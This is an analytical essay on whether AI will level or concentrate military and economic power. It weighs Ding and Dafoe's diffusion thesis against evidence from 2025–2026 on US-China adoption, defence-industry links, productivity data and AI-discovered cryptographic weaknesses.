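Horowitz now separates cheap precision weapons from advanced AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a podcast recorded in late 2025, he describes an era of "precise mass", in which almost any country can make accurate weapons cheaply and in large numbers. These weapons combine some autonomy with commercial manufacturing and guidance technology that is about fifty years old. But he says, "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons." He and Kahn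 add that precise mass could also help the strongest countries if they invested in it, and that the United States spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding such weapons.

Horowitz expects the gains from AI itself to go to whoever adopts it best. He thinks the winners in periods like this are militaries with "organizational capital", the ability to change how they work about as fast as the technology changes. He told Schneider that American companies might lead in AI breakthroughs while the US government lags in using them, and that China might arrive later and adopt faster. Ding and Dafoe also think adoption matters more than invention, but they see access to a civilian industry as the main obstacle, while Horowitz thinks it is the military's own organisation. The record of Britain, Germany and the United States before 1914 fits Horowitz's account better.

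Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lend some support to the levelling view. Scharre cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in October 2025 the best of them trailed the leading models by only three months. In mid-2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which topped a popular coding benchmark. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* put it at about the level of the flagship model that Anthropic had replaced a month earlier. AI companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power, as an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations warns, but they cannot take back a model that a foreign army has already downloaded.

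They can still refuse to sell it computing time. When Horowitz made the case for levelling in 2018, he assumed that a finished algorithm would be cheap to run. That is no longer true of the most capable models when they are used on a large scale. Scharre himself compares computing power to factory capacity in the industrial age and expects a country's total computing power to determine its strength in AI, which fits awkwardly in an essay about levelling. Both points are probably right. A small state can run a very good model for one headquarters, but it cannot supply three million people with one, as the Pentagon is attempting to do.

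### Links to industry in China and the United States

Much therefore depends on which militaries have better links to civilian industry. Ding and Dafoe say in a footnote that China's military had weak links in information technology, citing the 2013 edition of a book by the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung. That evidence was already old when the article appeared. China has since made "military-civil fusion", the policy of moving civilian technology into military use, a national priority.

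Ruzic thinks the policy works. In his account, China supplies its forces with commercial AI through permanent channels, whereas Western governments improvise such channels in a crisis and Russia lacks the commercial industry to draw on. But he acknowledges that he deduces this from doctrine, exercises and official papers, because outsiders cannot observe how Chinese institutions handle procurement.

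Contract notices are more direct evidence. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the largest suppliers, but most of the organisations that won more than one contract were companies that declared no state ownership. A contract does not prove that soldiers use the product or use it well, but these awards make it hard to call such links weak.

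The US military's links with AI companies have come under strain at the same time. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while the company wanted limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Scharre reports that more than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands, and that in April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to keep its models out of all classified work. The military can now lose engineers over how it plans to use their work, whereas the army of 1910 lost electricians to better pay.

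All this makes the condition in Ding and Dafoe's argument less secure than it looked in 2023, although the Pentagon still uses commercial AI on a very large scale. China has a large AI industry and appears to be using it, so AI may well narrow the gap between the two strongest militaries while both pull further ahead of countries that lack both the engineers and the data centres.

### Engineers, star researchers and codes

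Ding and Dafoe rank a wide pool of AI engineers above "star researchers or cutting-edge technical capabilities" because someone has to adapt general models to many specific uses. The best models hold their lead only briefly, which supports this ranking. If a rival can download a model nearly as good within months, having the best model is worth less than having enough people to apply a good one.

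Ding and Dafoe's own historical evidence fits their argument less neatly. They quote a historian who wrote that British signals intelligence in the First World War used the best scientists and electrical engineers of the day. Codebreaking has always depended on small groups of exceptional people, and a single success can matter more than many modest improvements in logistics.

Events in December 2026 are therefore a hard case for the claim. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government about them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).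 On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They believe the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

Nobody has reported a military use of these findings, and the public does not know how practical an attack would be. But any advantage would come purely from cutting-edge capability. Two companies with the most advanced models found something that the world's many other AI engineers apparently had not, and a small team at an intelligence agency could exploit it. A country with many good engineers but no frontier laboratory would have nothing to exploit, and might not know that its own messages were exposed.

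Defence, by contrast, takes many ordinary engineers and probably years, because a military has to find and replace a weak cipher in its radios, satellites, weapons and supply systems. Ding and Dafoe's claim holds up well for defence, as it does for most of what armed forces want from AI.

The attacker's lead may also be short. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the best AI hacking abilities of the time would be widely available within 12 to 18 months. But a year is a long time in codebreaking, where reading a single telegram in 1917 let Britain change the course of the First World War.

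## Economic power and Ding's later theory of diffusion

A country can gain military power from AI even if its armed forces hardly use it, as long as AI makes the civilian firms that arm and supply them more productive. Ding and Dafoe describe this as a productivity spillover, and their main example is the electrified factory. In a 1919 survey, many leading American electrical manufacturers estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of their plants had supported the government's needs. The War Industries Board, which coordinated American war production, restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres so that arms makers would have enough. In the Second World War, American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

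The dates in this account are hard to reconcile. Ding and Dafoe write that American electrification took off only in the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions, and they cite electricity's share of factory horsepower as one sign of this. But by their own figures that share had already passed half by 1919. The 1920s date is more plausible for productivity, since many owners bought motors long before they rearranged their plants to use them well. But if the productivity gains came that late, they cannot explain much of the war production of 1914–18, which Ding and Dafoe attribute partly to cheap electricity. If the gains came earlier, they could help explain that production, but the delay on which the 2050s forecast is based would be shorter.

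The Second World War is a safer example because factories had converted to electricity by then. Even so, the effect of electricity cannot be separated from the effect of the American economy's size.

A footnote on Germany raises the question Ding took up next. Between 1907 and 1933 the electric share of power in German manufacturing rose from 20 to 76 per cent, about as fast as in the United States, but German industry remained less productive. Ding and Dafoe attribute this to Germany's inefficient use of its electrical systems, which suggests that two countries could install motors at much the same rate and get quite different results.

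### From military power to economic leadership

Ding spent the next few years studying why some countries get more out of a new technology than others. According to *Research*, his page of publication summaries, he developed his answer in journal articles from 2023 and 2024 and in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). His diffusion thesis is that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, even if another country invented it.

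In his later book, Ding kept two ideas from "Engines of Power". The first is that a general-purpose technology transforms an economy only after spreading through many sectors, which takes a long time. The second is that a broad base of engineers matters more than a few brilliant ones. Ding calls the education and training systems that widen this base "skill infrastructure". Examples include mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures during the first industrial revolution, and computer science degrees in the computer age.

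Ding's later theory tries to explain economic leadership rather than military effectiveness. Productivity spillover, one of two pathways in the article, has in effect become the whole theory, because Ding thinks a country's military influence depends on its growth in the long run.

In his later work, Ding also argues against a different theory, the "leading sector" view that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. On that view, Germany should have become the economic leader before the First World War because of its chemical industry, and Japan in the late twentieth century because of its electronics firms. Ding argues that the United States came out ahead both times because it spread technologies with broader uses through more of its economy.

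Electricity plays a surprisingly small part in this history. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews in *Asia Policy* with a reply by Ding, describes his main cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution by mechanising many trades. The United States overtook Britain with machine tools and interchangeable parts, and later held off Japan by spreading computers. Drezner names electricity as one of the leading sectors that earlier scholars had emphasised too much. Electricity's role is probably minor because its gains arrived in the 1920s, too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain before the First World War. Ding's book therefore adds examples of slow diffusion, but it doesn't test electricity's timetable again.

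Ding then applied the thesis to China and concluded that the country is weaker than it looks. In 2023, Ding told the Senate intelligence committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity to spread inventions as well as make them. On AI in particular, Ding's essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* points to China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies and to regulatory obstacles.

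Ding has also drafted a paper that measures how much civilian and defence industries share research, know-how, facilities and investment. By that measure, China lags well behind the United States. If he is right, the many Chinese military contracts that go to private AI companies make the links between China's civilian and defence industries look stronger than they are.

### What the reviewers disputed

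Drezner, whose argument for a levelling effect Ding and Dafoe had disputed, finds Ding's book persuasive about the past but of limited use today. He objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He adds that if such a technology takes a generation to spread, power transitions begin decades before they occur, and few politicians plan that far ahead. He also calls the argument "devoid of politics" because it leaves out the trade-offs a government would face in helping a technology to spread.

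Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify such technologies early, for example by counting how many different classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. This is a partial answer, because a patent count can show that people are trying a technology in many fields but not that productivity will follow. He accepts that wide adoption poses a particular political difficulty, because its benefits are spread thinly over many groups, while support for one key industry has a smaller set of winners. He thinks leaders can at least avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers, but he leaves open whether they can act on such a long-term view.

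David Kang, a scholar of East Asia at the University of Southern California, thinks Japan never had a chance of overtaking the United States because its population was too small. China, with four times the American population, would need only a quarter of American output per person to match the total. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 per cent of American output per person and 71 per cent of total output. China's total output is now around 65 per cent of America's, and China is further behind in efficiency than Japan was. These figures show that Japan was a serious challenger, but not that it fell back because computers spread too slowly there. Kang's explanation is that Japan avoided economic reform for decades and grew by less than 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019.

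Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, ask how to recognise good skill infrastructure before its results are known. Ding concedes that the book does not specify this, and suggests that decentralised systems may respond faster to new demands for skills. Without a way to recognise good skill infrastructure in advance, it is hard to check his judgement that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and might therefore drive its own diffusion. Ding does not address that question in his reply, and it had become much more pressing by the end of 2026.

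### The marathon and the pressure to adopt

Ding has since based advice on the thesis. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argued that the United States was preparing for the wrong contest with China. He repeated the argument early in 2026 in the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA*.

Ding says many people in Washington's national security circles imagine a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. They expect someone to win it within a few years and gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. Ding instead expects a "diffusion marathon" that lasts decades and has no obvious finish line. For him, the important question is whether breakthroughs at the leading laboratories reach small and medium-sized businesses in Iowa, where he grew up, or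 in the inland Chinese province of Qinghai. He still cites electricity's four-decade delay as evidence, so five years of rapid AI progress had not changed his basic timetable.

Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In February 2025 he gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, about whether anyone controls technological change. He said that a new technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition "forces us through". Once one group uses the technology to gain an advantage, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose resources to them.

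Dafoe's account explains why useful technologies spread even where people would prefer to do without them, but not how fast they spread. American factory owners competed hard with one another and still took four decades to electrify, because the machine tools and trained staff they needed did not exist yet. A rival's adoption also puts no pressure on anyone until it gives the rival a real advantage. The account is therefore compatible with a slow start, but the later stages of adoption should go quickly, because once one firm or army has a method that clearly works, the others have to copy it or lose ground.

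### The economic record of 2026

Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard and the last of the *Asia Policy* reviewers, asked what counts as successful uptake of a technology, and by whose measure. This matters in practice for AI because estimates of how many American businesses use it differ by a factor of four. The Census Bureau's regular survey put the share at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. By December it had reached a quarter, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. But NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 78 per cent of American firms reported using AI. Size probably explains part of the gap, since larger firms use AI more and most American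 businesses are very small.

The executives in that survey used AI themselves for about an hour and a half a week on average. Nearly nine in ten said it had had no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and the estimated average gain was 0.29 per cent. Factory owners were at a similar stage when they had bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts.

The executives expect more from the next three years, with an average forecast productivity gain of 1.4 per cent. The Americans among them forecast 2.3 per cent. That would be about three-quarters of a percentage point a year, which is a lot for an economy whose productivity normally grows by about 2 per cent a year. American employees expect only 0.9 per cent over the same three years.

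National statistics do not yet show a clear break in American productivity growth. Productivity rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is close to the average since the Second World War. The annualised rate for the third quarter alone was 3.6 per cent, but only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports. Quarterly figures are volatile, and these do not separate AI from other causes. Still, the weak manufacturing figure matters most for military power, because factories make an army's weapons. AI's effect on industry is easier to see in construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that building data centres has created 319,000 jobs, compared with 208,000 layoffs that employers have blamed on AI.

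Comparisons between the United States and China are even less certain. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares surveys by McKinsey, Microsoft and the software company SAS, along with a count of factory robots.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 (SAS) | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations using AI, 2025 (McKinsey; Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
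| Working-age people using AI, 2025 (Microsoft) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

Surveys differ on whether China is well ahead, level or well behind in AI adoption, and experts are just as divided. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to use in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), an interview recorded in October, the economist Martin Chorzempa explains why China may not be as far ahead as many people assume.

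The United States and China may simply be spreading AI through different parts of their economies. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises a RAND study of companies that develop AI. The American companies work more on software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, while the Chinese ones work more on robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy. These companies sell AI rather than use it, but they presumably choose fields where they expect customers.

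Ding's case for American strength rests on software engineers, cloud computing and adoption by businesses, and the United States clearly leads in cloud computing. But China's robots may matter more for productivity spillover into weapons. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements without AI, and China has many factories to put them in. Still, a plant that already runs on robots has much of the equipment AI would need to control production.

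American companies have also begun to build on Chinese models. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. This fits the diffusion thesis well, since an American firm is gaining from technology that a Chinese firm developed. It also means that some of the American adoption counted in surveys depends on Chinese innovation.

### Whether AI can speed its own adoption

These surveys describe economies in which people still do most of the adapting. Factories needed trained engineers and new layouts to make good use of electricity, but AI might do much of the equivalent work itself. It could write the software that connects a model to a company's old databases, plan how to reorganise an office, and research the next complementary innovation. Each improvement in AI would then bring the next one sooner, which improvements in dynamos could not do. In that case, electricity's timetable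 would be a poor guide to AI's, and so would the statistics of 2026, because growth that feeds on itself can look unremarkable until shortly before it becomes very fast.

AI has spread fast, but this does not show that it is speeding its own adoption. CSIS cites Microsoft's claim that AI has spread faster than any other general-purpose technology, outpacing the smartphone, the radio and the internet. Chatbots reach people through phones and computers they already own, whereas electricity first required power stations and wires.

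If AI did the adapting, complementary innovations would no longer be limited by the pace of human research. This would also threaten the part of the theory that Ding cares about most, because if firms can rent AI engineers, a country's supply of human engineers matters less and its supply of computing power matters more. But some of the adapting is much easier to automate than the rest. A programmer can test new software within minutes, while a hospital or supply depot that reorganises its work may wait a year to learn whether the change helped, and needs its staff to go along with it in the meantime.

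The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general version of this reply in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI can spread no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change, even when the technology improves quickly.

The US Navy's slow adoption of radio supports them, because radio threatened senior officers' authority and a better radio would have threatened it more. Executives who used AI for only an hour and a half a week in the winter of 2025–26 probably weren't held back by a lack of capable models either.

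Dafoe's point about competition counts against a slow timetable, however, because organisations can hold out only as long as their rivals do. A new company that builds its work around AI from the start has no old structure to defend, and it can take customers from one that does. The more capable AI becomes, the less time established companies have to change. Armed forces face no new entrants in peacetime and cannot go bankrupt, so if AI does speed its own adoption, the effect should appear first in the civilian economy. Productivity spillover might then strengthen a military before it has learned to use AI well. Turning those productivity gains into weapons would still require new factories, machine tools and raw materials, which take much longer to build or mine than AI needs to plan them.
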